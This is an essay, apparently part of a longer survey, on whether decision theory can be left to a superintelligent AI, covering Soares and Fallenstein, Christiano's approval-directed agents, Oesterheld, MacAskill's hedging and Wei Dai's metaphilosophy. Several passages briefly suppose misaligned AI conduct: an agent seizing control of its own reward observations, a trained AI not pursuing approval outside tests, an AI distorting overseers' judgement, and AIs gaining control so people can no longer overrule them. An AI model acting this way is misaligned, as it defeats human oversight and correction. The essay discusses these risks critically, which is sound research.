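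It is harder to say whether decision theory can be left to an AI. Good decisions help with almost any goal, so an AI would want to make them. But Soares and Fallenstein argue in their decision theory paper, using examples involving blackmail, that an agent improves its decisions by the standard it already has and may never correct the standard itself. In the agenda, they add that causal decision theory (CDT) seems good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, even though the system might systematically act in undesirable ways. If that is right, engineers could build a superintelligence without fixing the theory.

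Their general reason for caution is that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before anyone understands exactly what the task is. They give the example of revising one's confidence in a claim when new evidence comes in. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the other 990. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is:

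9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

When a test catches nine cases in ten, it is easy to assume wrongly that a positive result means a 90% chance of having the condition. Anyone who knows Bayes' theorem can ask a machine for quick approximations in cases too large to calculate exactly, and will know what the machine is supposed to approximate. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and might well have been satisfied with a machine that answered 90%.

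### Poe's argument about chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no particular move follows from the position, and the opponent's reply is open too. Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess. (There was a man hidden inside the Turk, so he was right about that machine.)

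In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfect chess. The machine lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these endings, assigning each position the best result it can reach from there if it is the machine's turn, or the worst result for the machine if it is the opponent's. Once it has worked back to the current position, it plays the move with the best result.

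The full tree of chess moves is far too large for any computer to search, but Shannon's description of that search shows what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without such a description we could hardly justify confidence in a rule of thumb such as counting the pieces. They want a similar description for intelligent agents in general.

Decision theory has further to go than the comparison suggests. Poe already knew what checkmate was, so he could have found out how good a real chess machine was by playing against it, without any theory of how it worked. Decision theorists have no such agreed standard of success in the cases that divide them.

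### The circuit that became a radio

Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing can't fully replace theory, using an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell wanted a circuit that produces an oscillating signal, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many designs, keeps the ones that score best and varies them. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers and amplified them. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would have had no such signals to pick up.

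The radio passed the test, but presumably it would have stopped working if someone had moved the computers. Something similar could happen if people asked an AI for the decision rule that earns the most in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the copy prisoner's dilemma. A rule that only listed the best answer to each of the three would get a perfect score and be useless in a fourth case. People could add more problems, but a superintelligent AI would meet situations that nobody had thought to include.

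Soares and Fallenstein want to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain a system's success before the system exists, but people can work on stating the problem now.

People who hold this view accept that some problems can be left until after the first smarter-than-human systems are built. Those systems could help to design safer and more reliable ones, if people could trust their research enough. So people should concentrate on what they need to build a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system". Supporters of delegation could accept this position almost word for word, but the two sides still disagree about how much decision theory that first reliable system needs.

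### Removing confusion

In *Comment on decision theory*, written when he worked at MIRI, Bensinger says that MIRI's researchers study decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination reveal holes in our understanding of what good reasoning is. He denies that they are looking for the right theory to program into an AI.

He quotes Soares, who describes the whole AI problem as finding an input that makes a function's output large. The input is the AI's next action, and the output is how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. Soares says we need decision theory to pick the right version of that "if". In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a perfect search for the highest value returns "defect" with the causal reading of "if" and "cooperate" with the logical one. If the builders have chosen the wrong function, a more intelligent search will only find the wrong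 action more reliably.

Bensinger accepts that, with enough trial and error, people might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities without understanding probability theory themselves. Evolution produced humans that way. But the builders would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs were promising or how safe a proposed design would be, or to find the root cause when something went wrong. He compares decision theory to the theory of gravity, which looks nothing like the work of building a rocket but makes that work much easier to plan.

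Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, calls this kind of progress "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, whereas a student today can learn a coherent theory of infinity from a book. One confusion he remembers from discussions of AI in 1998 is the idea that a machine clever enough to kill us would also see that it shouldn't. This is close to the assumption behind Yudkowsky's 1997 plan.

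If the purpose of the research is to remove confusion, even an unfinished theory can be useful. For example, builders who know how a proof-searching agent can reason itself into taking five dollars instead of ten know one fault to look for, even if nobody has found a satisfactory alternative design. The research is still worth doing if an AI may later rewrite its own decision rule, because the builders need to know what they are asking it to improve.

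But it is hard to tell whether this research is working. Soares admits that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Some machine learning researchers doubt that the research will help with the first powerful systems. They point out that updateless decision theory does little to explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and that ordinary machine learning explains it better. Defenders answer that older theories of ideal reasoning, such as probability theory and game theory, contributed a lot to how people learned to build such programs. That is true, but it took a long time, and most abstract theories have had no such success.

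### Philosophers work without a specification

Philosophers have made some progress without ever being given a specification of a correct answer. Probability theory, which Soares and Fallenstein use as their example of understanding a task before delegating it, began this way. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes when two gamblers break off a game early. In one of Pascal's cases, each player has staked 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and the score is 2–1. If the leader won the next round, he would get 64. If he lost it, the players would be level and could take 32 each. He is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, so Pascal gave him 48. Fermat agreed with this answer, though neither man had axioms of probability to work from. The modern ones date from 1933.

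Soares himself gives two more examples. Archimedes did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before anyone formalised it. Michael Faraday discovered many facts about electromagnetism by following an intuition he could not formalise.

People can therefore find a right answer without a specification. A machine we build might also have a procedure that we can't write down, just as Pascal had one that nobody had written down. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only as a claim about confidence, which is how he stated it. An AI might do good philosophy for reasons its builders don't understand, but they would then need some other reason to trust it.

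The history that Soares tells also suggests a reply. Faraday could pass on what he knew only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell read them and put the content into a few equations. Other researchers could then learn it accurately and build on it. People who delegate a problem also have to pass it on accurately. An intuition that someone can use but can't yet explain may be enough for her own research but a poor basis for instructing a machine.

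Philosophy teachers would object that they pass on unformalised skills all the time, by example and criticism, and an AI might learn in the same way. The method is riskier with an AI, because a teacher can count on her students to have minds much like her own, and a student who learns the wrong lesson seldom does much harm. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI trained on many scenes of happy humans labelled "good" and suffering humans labelled "bad". The simplest lesson that fits may be that humans value human-shaped things that act happy, and the AI might then build a lot of smiling puppets. An AI trained on examples of good philosophical arguments might similarly learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not they are sound.

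A precise specification can also be wrong. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence that scores an agent by how much reward it obtains, with the reward defined by what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein object that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their own observations and feed themselves whatever counts as reward. Dai argues in *On the purposes of decision theory research* that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any such definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could search for years and still not rule out having missed a flaw.

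Formal work makes mistakes easier to find, though Dai is right that it cannot provide certainty. Legg and Hutter stated their measure exactly, so critics could work out what a high-scoring agent would do and reject the measure before anyone built such an agent. Solomonoff's method, one of Dai's own examples, treats the reasoner as separate from the world it predicts, and critics could point to that assumption because Solomonoff had written it down. A request to "find a good decision theory" has no such details to examine.

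### If no theory arrives in time

Soares and Fallenstein recognize that their research may well fail, either because no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists or because somebody builds a smarter-than-human system first. Their fallback is to have the AI estimate what humans would have wanted. Anyone who relies on it must trust the AI to make that one decision well using its initial decision rule. They doubt that the decision theory of 2014 was good enough even for this.

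A commenter on Dai's essay sees the plan as circular, because people want a safe AI to solve decision theory but need to solve decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai replied that the only way he saw to avoid leaving some of the work to a superintelligent AI was a worldwide agreement not to build one until the research was complete. He would like such an agreement but does not think it feasible.

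Handing decision theory to an AI is viciously circular only if the AI needs the finished theory to start. Pascal divided the stakes correctly without the probability axioms of 1933, and an AI may be able to study counterfactuals sensibly without a complete theory of them. Soares and Fallenstein allow for this when they say that the fallback may require an improved understanding of decision theory rather than a full formalisation.

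Builders who settled for CDT as a starting rule would still have to specify which part of the machine counts as the agent's action, which actions are available to it, and what counts as an observation. If a camera fails and sends a false image, for instance, they need to have decided whether the agent has observed the image or only a fault. These questions are narrower than the question of what makes a decision good, and a team could answer them without agreeing about Newcomb's problem. But the AI would need the answers to make any decision, including decisions about how to look for a better theory.

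## The view that decision theory can be delegated through human judgment

Under Soares and Fallenstein's fallback, the AI still needs a trustworthy decision rule before it can act on its estimate of what people want. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes avoiding this requirement by having people judge the AI's actions rather than the resulting worlds. Working out what "if" means in "what would happen if" then becomes part of the judging, so the builders do not have to settle it beforehand.

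### From judging worlds to judging actions

Christiano assumes that his preferences are too complicated to write down, so he defines them through a procedure:

U(w) = how good he would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

Idealised reflection means, roughly, thinking for as long as it takes, with all the help he could use. Intuitively, a powerful AI should then take the action a for which this quantity is largest:

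E[U(w) | do(a)]

Here E stands for the expected value and do(a) for the supposition that the AI takes action a. The rival theories disagree about how to read that supposition, and the formula also leaves open which probabilities to use. Christiano would like to leave both questions to the AI, so he defines another function, which applies to actions:

U'(a) = how good he would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

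The AI takes the action with the highest E[U'(a)]. This formula no longer contains the supposition. U' is like a table with one entry for every possible action, and the AI is merely unsure what the entries are. If people would eventually adopt some theory of counterfactuals, the entries already reflect that theory. Until the AI knows the entries, it acts on its best estimates of them.

This approach avoids the mistake of the proof-searching agent that takes five dollars instead of ten. An AI that compares U'(take the 5) with U'(take the 10) doesn't need to prove what would happen if it took the ten, because U'(take the 10) is high whether or not the AI ever takes it. The person judging still has to imagine the AI taking the ten, but people do that without effort.

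Christiano admits that the move "feels like a bit of a cheat". He replies that engineers will still have to build an AI that can reason about the consequences of its actions, whatever definition they use, but a definition can let them avoid committing to one philosophical account of what that reasoning should calculate. He adds that U' seems no harder to define than U and may be easier, since possible worlds are enormous and actions are "close to home". A program that could calculate one expectation could probably calculate the other.

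This is a good reply, and it also partly answers Yudkowsky's argument about the free will program. Unlike the person writing that program, Christiano's builders can say that the output should match what certain people would conclude. This turns a philosophical question into a question about people, though the builders cannot check the AI's answer directly without doing the reflection themselves.

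### The two problems he sees

Judging an action often requires knowing its consequences, so the reflection has to be powerful enough to work them out. Christiano does not think this is a serious obstacle, because the judge only needs to be as wise as the AI. A benefit that would make people approve of an action can influence the AI's choice only if the AI can predict that approval.

He illustrates the point in a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which one if they reflected for long enough. But to steer the AI towards the better bet, they only need to think for as long as the AI can, with the evidence the AI has. Judging a whole future, by contrast, might require them to learn more than humanity now knows and become radically different people.

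The argument is less convincing for decision theory than for diamonds. The AI can show a judge its evidence about the boxes, but its reasons for preferring one theory of counterfactuals might be too hard for her to follow. In that case the AI could not use its own insight. Christiano accepts a drawback of this kind in *Approval directed agents*, where he says that the quality of the AI's decisions is limited by whichever is less able, the AI or its overseer. He hopes to raise the limit by giving the overseer more time, computers and assistants, including other AIs.

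Christiano is more concerned about the AI's internal workings. A superintelligent AI probably won't score every action. It will have to decide what to think about, and it may consist of many parts that make their own decisions. Engineers may find that such a system is coherent only if it is organised around maximising E[U(w)], and he does not know whether E[U'(a)] would work as well. Understanding decision theory might help explain how the parts produce the system's behaviour. He calls this the best reason to study the subject today, though he thinks the case is "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

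In *Abstract approval-direction* Christiano gives this reason even less weight. The AI's internal decisions matter through the action it takes, and people would give a bad action a bad score. A faulty internal rule would therefore be a concern only if it caused irreversible trouble while the AI was choosing a single action. He offers extortion as a possible example. Someone might run many copies of the AI's memory-management unit in settings that reward it for forgetting some critical fact, and so get the real unit to forget it. He does not take this threat very seriously.

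His answer is persuasive if each action is small. But designing a successor could also count as one action, and an AI might work on it for a year. A faulty internal rule would then have plenty of time to do damage.

### Newcomb's problem when the verdict is uncertain

Suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem before anyone has finished reflecting. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to people eventually endorsing the evidential values and 0.3 to their endorsing the causal ones. As before, p is the chance that box B is full.

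| Reflection endorses | One box | Both boxes | Lead of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential values (0.7) | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| Causal values (0.3) | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | −$1,000 |

The expected lead of one box is:

0.7 × $979,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $685,000

So the AI takes one box, and would do so even if it thought the causal verdict much more likely. Let q be the probability of the evidential verdict. The two choices tie when q × 979,000 = (1 − q) × 1,000, which gives q ≈ 0.001. If the AI took its probabilities from the decision theorists' answers in the PhilPapers survey, taking one box would still come out about $205,000 ahead. The AI would go against most specialists because the minority thinks the choice makes a much larger difference.

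Philosophers discuss such choices under the name of decision-theoretic uncertainty. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that a decision theory should take account of uncertainty about decision theory itself. One way to do so is to give each action its expected value under each theory, weighted by one's confidence in the theory:

value(a) = P(EDT) × (evidential value of a) + P(CDT) × (causal value of a)

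The calculation above has this form, except that the AI's probabilities concern what people would conclude and not which theory is correct.

MacAskill supports the idea with a pair of cases. In both, the opaque box is empty unless the predictor, who never makes a mistake, predicted that you would take only that box. In the first case, the opaque box, if filled, holds a million doses of a life-saving cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. If EDT is right, taking both boxes risks a million lives for some gum. In the second case, the opaque box, if filled, holds a million doses and the gum, and the transparent box also holds a million doses. If CDT is right, taking only the opaque box risks a million lives for some gum. Hedging between the theories explains why many people would want to take one box in the first case and both in the second, though EDT recommends taking one box in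 each case and CDT recommends taking two.

MacAskill thinks hedging also explains why the smoking lesion seems to count against EDT and why the Psychopath Button seems to count against CDT. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is almost sure he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he should press it, which seems reckless. MacAskill concludes that allowing for uncertainty strengthens the case for CDT.

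In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and three colleagues use the same idea to recommend acting on EDT. They consider an altruist who faces Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure in place of money. Box A holds one dose, and box B holds ten or none. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is better by 8.8 doses under EDT, while taking both boxes is better by one dose under CDT. Someone only 1% confident in EDT should therefore take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1.

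But other people may face similar problems and reason in similar ways. If the altruist takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, so under EDT the benefit to their patients counts in favour of taking one box. Under CDT that benefit doesn't count, because her choice does not cause theirs. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should take one box if her doing so is evidence that each of 1,025 other people is just 1% more likely to do the same. Software can need far fewer agents, because they can be exact copies. If an AI and eleven copies each face the problem, EDT's lead is 12 × 8.8 = 105.6 doses, and 1% confidence in EDT is enough to favour taking one box.

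The two papers are compatible because one is about which theory to believe and the other is about how to act while unsure. A causal decision theorist who is convinced but not quite certain can still take one box in case that theory is wrong.

### Objections to hedging

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that hedging may be a mistake. A person could instead follow the theory she finds most likely. If she is unsure whether to hedge, she seems to need a further theory about that uncertainty, then another about the uncertainty that remains, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues assume that someone will find a solution to this regress.

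One argument for making some allowance for uncertainty about decision theory uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which lives depend on the choice. Before choosing, the agent can buy a book from the year 10,000 that contains the correct decision theory, with arguments that convince everyone. The book costs $5. Under evidential decision theory, buying the book and then taking one box is worse than taking one box immediately. Under causal decision theory, buying it and then taking both boxes is worse than taking both immediately. So neither theory on its own recommends buying the book, even though the price is trivial compared with the stakes.

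An AI that hedges between decision theories would pay to learn which one is correct, but might not pay very much. If it gives causal decision theory a probability of 0.3 and the rival theory 0.7, it would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Learning the correct theory would change its choice only if that theory were causal, and would then gain it $1,000, so the information is worth 0.3 × $1,000 = $300. This is slightly worrying for anyone who expects a delegated AI to keep investigating decision theory, because when one theory's stakes are far larger, the AI has little reason to find out whether that theory is true.

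Hedging also requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues say that EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so both should value any given outcome equally. On this scale, the stakes are not always higher under EDT. If your evil twin faces a half-sized version of your problem and gives his winnings to a charity that undoes your good work, his correlated choice lowers the stakes under EDT and leaves them unchanged under CDT. They think such cases are rare. But in an infinite universe, at least one method of comparing infinite values implies that any confidence in EDT above zero is enough for hedging to favor the option EDT recommends.

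Christiano's AI would get these problems from its scoring system. In *Approval directed agents* he imagines an AI deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If she gives the best action a score of 1 and every other action 0, the AI will drive across, because that is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano recommends using scores that reflect how much is at stake, or giving crossing a high score only if the AI knows the bridge is safe.

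The same choice of scoring affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose the AI gives the evidential verdict a probability of 0.3. If scores reflect dollars, taking one box leads by 0.3 × $979,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = $293,000. If the best action scores 1 and the other scores 0, taking both boxes leads by 0.7 to 0.3. Someone has to choose a scoring system before the AI starts, and in doing so takes a side on whether to hedge.

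### What the overseer is allowed to see

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an AI that chooses its actions to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer scores each action by the expected value of what the AI's designer wants. The overseer uses a decision theory to calculate the score, and the AI uses its own to pursue it. Oesterheld proves that what the overseer can see determines which of the two theories decides the AI's actions.

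He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the AI has made. After that, she learns nothing more from the AI's choice, so the score tracks the money. The AI uses its own rule to decide how to get as much money as possible.

In the other version, someone secretly invests the money for the designer's benefit, and the overseer sees only whether the AI took one box or two, so she has to infer the payout. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an overseer using EDT scores one box at $900,000 and two boxes at $101,000. An overseer using CDT scores two boxes $1,000 higher than one. The score now depends on the action alone, so an AI using CDT and an AI using EDT both choose whatever the overseer's theory favours.

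| | AI uses CDT, overseer uses EDT | AI uses EDT, overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money | both boxes | one box |
| Overseer sees only the action | one box | both boxes |

When an overseer who believes in CDT sees only that the AI took one box, she agrees that it has probably won a million dollars. If her score reflects this, she teaches the AI to act on EDT. To make it act on CDT, she has to give scores that differ from her estimate of how well it did.

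The result supports Christiano's proposal and adds a condition. Oesterheld concludes that if people want their own judgement to settle decision-theoretic questions, the overseer must score the AI's action before she observes anything new about the world. The AI may then learn more slowly, because the scores are less accurate. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, the builders have to align both her decision theory and the AI's.

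Christiano seems to have seen this. Oesterheld cites a comment in which Christiano treats it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action. But in *Approval directed agents*, Christiano also lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources an overseer might use. If the overseer knows what is in box B, she will score taking both boxes $1,000 higher, whatever the box holds. The AI's choice then depends on its own decision rule, because it will take both boxes if it treats the contents as fixed but only one if it treats its choice as evidence about them.

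Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision by an AI that already has a model of the world. It leaves out cases where two programs give the same answer because they run the same code, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, though he expects similar results there. He also notes that the "action" may be a whole policy, and that the best policy sometimes differs from the best individual acts. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a judge who imagines the AI facing two full boxes may well approve of taking both. If she is asked in advance which policy the AI should follow, she may prefer one that leaves the $1,000. The builders therefore have to decide whether to ask her about individual acts or policies.

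### What is still missing from the specification

Christiano says that V, his later name for U', has no formal definition until somebody defines "the user" and "upon reflection". He thinks these are hard problems, but that builders who gave the AI a goal in the ordinary way would face them too. He also thinks research on ideal rational agents would not help much with either.

Both long and short periods of reflection cause problems. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano prefers something like a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions, because a person who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. A few hours are enough to reject a plan to dismantle someone's brain for information, but are unlikely to resolve a dispute that has divided specialists since 1969, so the person's judgment about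 Newcomb's problem would mostly reflect what she already believed.

A longer process might do better, but somebody has to describe it. Christiano (2012) tried to do this precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He believed his proposal was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

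The AI also needs initial beliefs about what people would conclude. Christiano argues that the design makes no deep commitment to them, because the AI will defer to people about which beliefs later systems should start from. But its early actions will still depend on its initial beliefs. In Newcomb's problem these hardly matter, since any probability above 0.1% gives the same choice. When the stakes are nearly equal, the choice depends on the starting probabilities. The AI could ask a person if it had time, but a blackmailer may not allow that much. Christiano wants overseers to insist that the AI occasionally ask in important cases, even when it already knows the answer.

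Even a perfect definition of U' would not ensure that a trained AI maximises it. Christiano's preferred method is supervised learning, in which people label examples and the system learns to predict the labels. In *Approval directed agents* he warns that the AI with the most approval in tests need not seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet many humans do not try to have as many as possible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates the accuracy of an AI's beliefs from how closely its goals match those of the person delegating to it. An AI could forecast people's views on decision theory extremely well without acting on them.

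Supervised learning also changes what reflection means, because people now have to carry it out. Christiano imagines people and existing AI systems working together for perhaps a week on each example, and says it is a big open question whether this would inform them well enough. The AI might also find proposals that distort a person's judgement as soon as she reads them, a danger that Christiano says some safety researchers consider fatal to the approach.

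Much of the proposal's appeal is that people can correct mistakes later, since an AI that seeks approval would look for flaws in its own design if people wanted it to. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano was cautious about how long people could rely on this. He imagined 10 billion humans delegating work to 100 billion human-level AI systems. People might not know whether things were going well, and by the time they found out, the AIs might control whatever people would need to give the work to someone else. Under his proposal, people can correct a mistaken first guess about Newcomb's problem only while they can still overrule the AI.

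### Whether a forecast can replace a decision

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* that no AI, however capable, can make your decisions, though it may predict them better than you can. He compares this to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The machine runs the instructions, but the meaning of the source code still determines what they do, even if someone has deleted the text.

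Suppose a superintelligence shows you a formal proof that you will accept a job. You can decide to refuse whenever you see such a proof, and if you do, either the proof contains an error or the situation never occurs. The proof controls what you do only if your policy is to obey proofs about yourself, which Nesov thinks is "no way to live".

Several commenters objected that a superintelligence could choose what you see and hear so that you always decide as it wishes. One compared it to a cook who controls whether water boils without directing every movement of heat in the kettle. Nesov answered that someone manipulated that strongly is no longer present as the person making the decision. This makes his claim partly a matter of definition, and he accepts that it needs an account of which influences leave a person intact.

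The argument mostly does not apply to Christiano's proposal. His AI has to predict what people would judge, and Nesov accepts that it could do this. The people's own reasoning still determines the entries in the table, just as the source code determines what the machine does. Nesov aims his criticism more at plans to impose humanity's extrapolated volition from outside.

The argument does apply if people stop thinking and wait for the forecast. Suppose the AI announces that they would endorse one-boxing, and they adopt the view for that reason. The forecast comes true, but the opposite forecast would have come true as well. Nesov asks how a superintelligence could know what you decide if you wait for it to tell you. Deferring to the forecast is more dangerous in decision theory than in arithmetic, where people who defer to a wrong answer can still discover the mistake. Disputes like the one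 over Schwarz's blackmail case have no such agreed check. If some of these questions call for a choice as well as a discovery, people will have to form their views before the AI tells them its forecast.

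## The view that the AI must first be made good at philosophy

Christiano's proposal relies on people's reflection and on an AI that predicts where that reflection would lead. Wei Dai worries that neither the people nor the AI may be good enough at philosophy. He thinks a superintelligent AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, and he considers an AI that does bad philosophy a serious risk.

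A philosopher who follows CDT can read an argument against it and change her mind because the argument is good, without first calculating whether changing her mind would have good effects. Dai wants an AI that can do the same, rather than one that uses its old decision rule to choose a new one.

He worries less that the AI would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make some subtler mistake. For example, an AI might simulate a rival to find out which deals the rival will accept. If it simulates the rival for too long, the rival has a reason to commit to accepting only deals that favour itself, because the AI will see the commitment and give way. The better predictor lost in the same way in Slepnev's game. An AI could make this mistake while still studying how to avoid it.

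Dai therefore thinks it could be dangerous to spend superhuman amounts of computing on anything except philosophy, at least until that philosophy recommends something else. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he says that people who build a superintelligent AI will need it to do philosophy for them anyway. He expects that philosophy will otherwise fall behind other kinds of progress, with disastrous results.

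### Finding the method before the answer

A commenter objected that Dai had only moved the problem, because researchers who could make sure that an AI would find and fix every flaw in its decision theory would in effect have solved decision theory. Dai agreed, but he thought this was an easier way to solve it. He wrote that if you need to factor a large number, it is much easier to look for an algorithm than to factor the number yourself.

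Take 8,051 again. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order finds the factor 83 on her 23rd division. Fermat's method is to look for a square number that exceeds 8,051 by another square. The first candidate works:

90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7²

so 8,051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Anyone who knows a method for solving a problem can give the work to a machine, even if the method is slow. But as Yudkowsky argued in 2012, philosophy has no known procedure for getting the right answer. Dai's response is to look for one through metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how they get solved.

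*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) argues that philosophers have worked on general methods before. They worked on the methods of science rather than trying to settle every scientific question by philosophical argument, and they developed decision theory so that they would not have to treat each decision separately. Dai describes philosophy as a very slow problem-solving method that may work on any problem, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods.

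One weakness of the analogy is that we can test a factoring algorithm by multiplying its answers together, but we have no such test for a philosophical method. Yudkowsky raised another difficulty in an early exchange about updateless decision theory. Dai had found a decision rule long before he found the procedure people use to find such rules, which Yudkowsky took to suggest that the procedure is much harder to find. This is a good objection, since decision theorists have at least produced some candidate theories, while nobody has produced a convincing algorithm for philosophy.

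Dai's own experience made him doubt that working on decision theory directly would succeed either. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists the problems he was working on before he mostly switched to metaphilosophy. One concerns a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma once in random pairs. Most of the agents follow a logical decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody knows which are which. Suppose each agent has a 90% chance of meeting a logical agent, and use the payoffs from the copy prisoner's dilemma:

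- logical agents, who cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- CDT agents, who defect: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

The CDT agents finish ahead, so CDT looks better if we compare winnings within this population. But if every agent used CDT, each would earn only 1. Someone has to decide which comparison matters, and Dai wants an AI that could make that kind of judgement well.

### Black boxes and white boxes

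*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (Dai, 2013) considers how the builders of a very powerful AI could deal with unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve the problems themselves and program in the answers, but philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries, and the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet. The alternatives are to give the AI access to philosophers or to teach it philosophy.

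A "black-box" AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, though its builders do not understand what the philosophers are doing. Dai puts Christiano's early work on indirect normativity in this group. He objects that it is hard to test or repair something you don't understand. Such an AI might also need superhuman abilities before it could work out what the philosophers would conclude. In that case, its builders could not test it safely, and it might cause a disaster before it became good at philosophy.

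A commenter replied that the box contains only people, and that once engineers can run human minds on computers, they can test the box by ordinary means and test the AI separately on simpler boxes that they fully understand. Dai answered that cruder AI based on the brain would probably arrive before faithful copies of human minds, so waiting for the copies would take too long. This is less of a problem for Christiano's later proposal, because living people can start judging an AI's actions while it is still weak. But the AI's builders still wouldn't understand how those people do philosophy.

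The builders of a "white-box" AI would understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thinks this may be the most promising approach because few people have tried it, so there is no strong evidence that it is too hard for humans. He admits that the lack of visible progress is not encouraging. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, one such attempt, gives candidate definitions of philosophy and wisdom and tentatively formalises both, so that people could judge whether a piece of philosophy had succeeded and eventually automate the work.

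Machine learning is mostly a black-box approach, since a model can learn to imitate philosophers without anyone knowing how they reason. Dai divides that reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. In 2019 he thought that a model might learn to evaluate arguments, but that it would have too few examples to learn how philosophers propose new ones and could not observe the changes inside a philosopher's head. His doubt about proposing arguments now seems weaker, because language models do it fluently, but his doubt about the hidden changes still applies.

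Those changes matter because a philosopher can always revise an answer. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may edit its output forever. Even if the output stops changing and is right, nobody watching can tell when that has happened. A model might therefore match human philosophers for years and still reach different conclusions in the end. One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning not used to build them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems nobody has thought of yet.

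### Two basins of attraction

Dai concedes that people may never be sure an AI's philosophical method has no flaws, just as they can't be sure about its decision theory. He is less worried about the method because he thinks a slightly wrong one might correct itself. If so, the right method has a basin of attraction, which is a set of starting points that all lead to it.

An old recipe for the square root of 2 shows the idea. Take a guess x, divide 2 by it, and average the two numbers:

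new x = (x + 2/x) / 2

Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Any positive guess eventually leads to the same answer. But if you start from −1, you get −1.5, −1.4167 and −1.4142. If you wanted the positive root, repeating the recipe will never produce it, though every step is as accurate as before.

Dai guesses that correct metaphilosophy has a bigger basin of attraction than correct decision theory. It seems clear to him that the decision theory people use now is outside the right basin, while their way of doing philosophy is "plausibly" inside it. If so, an AI that started with a roughly human way of doing philosophy could improve it and then use it to fix its decision theory.

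*Decision Theory FAQ* describes repeated psychological findings that people fail to maximise expected utility in predictable ways. For instance, they let effort they have already spent affect choices about the future. Some basic training in microeconomics makes this mistake less likely, so people can at least improve with teaching.

Every major decision theory tells people to ignore past effort when it makes no difference to what happens next. On Newcomb's problem, decision theorists choose two boxes much more often than philosophers in general, but this supports Dai only if two boxes is the wrong answer. Better evidence for his view comes from what would probably happen to an agent that starts with CDT and rewrites itself. Many researchers expect it to arrive at Son-of-CDT and stop there.

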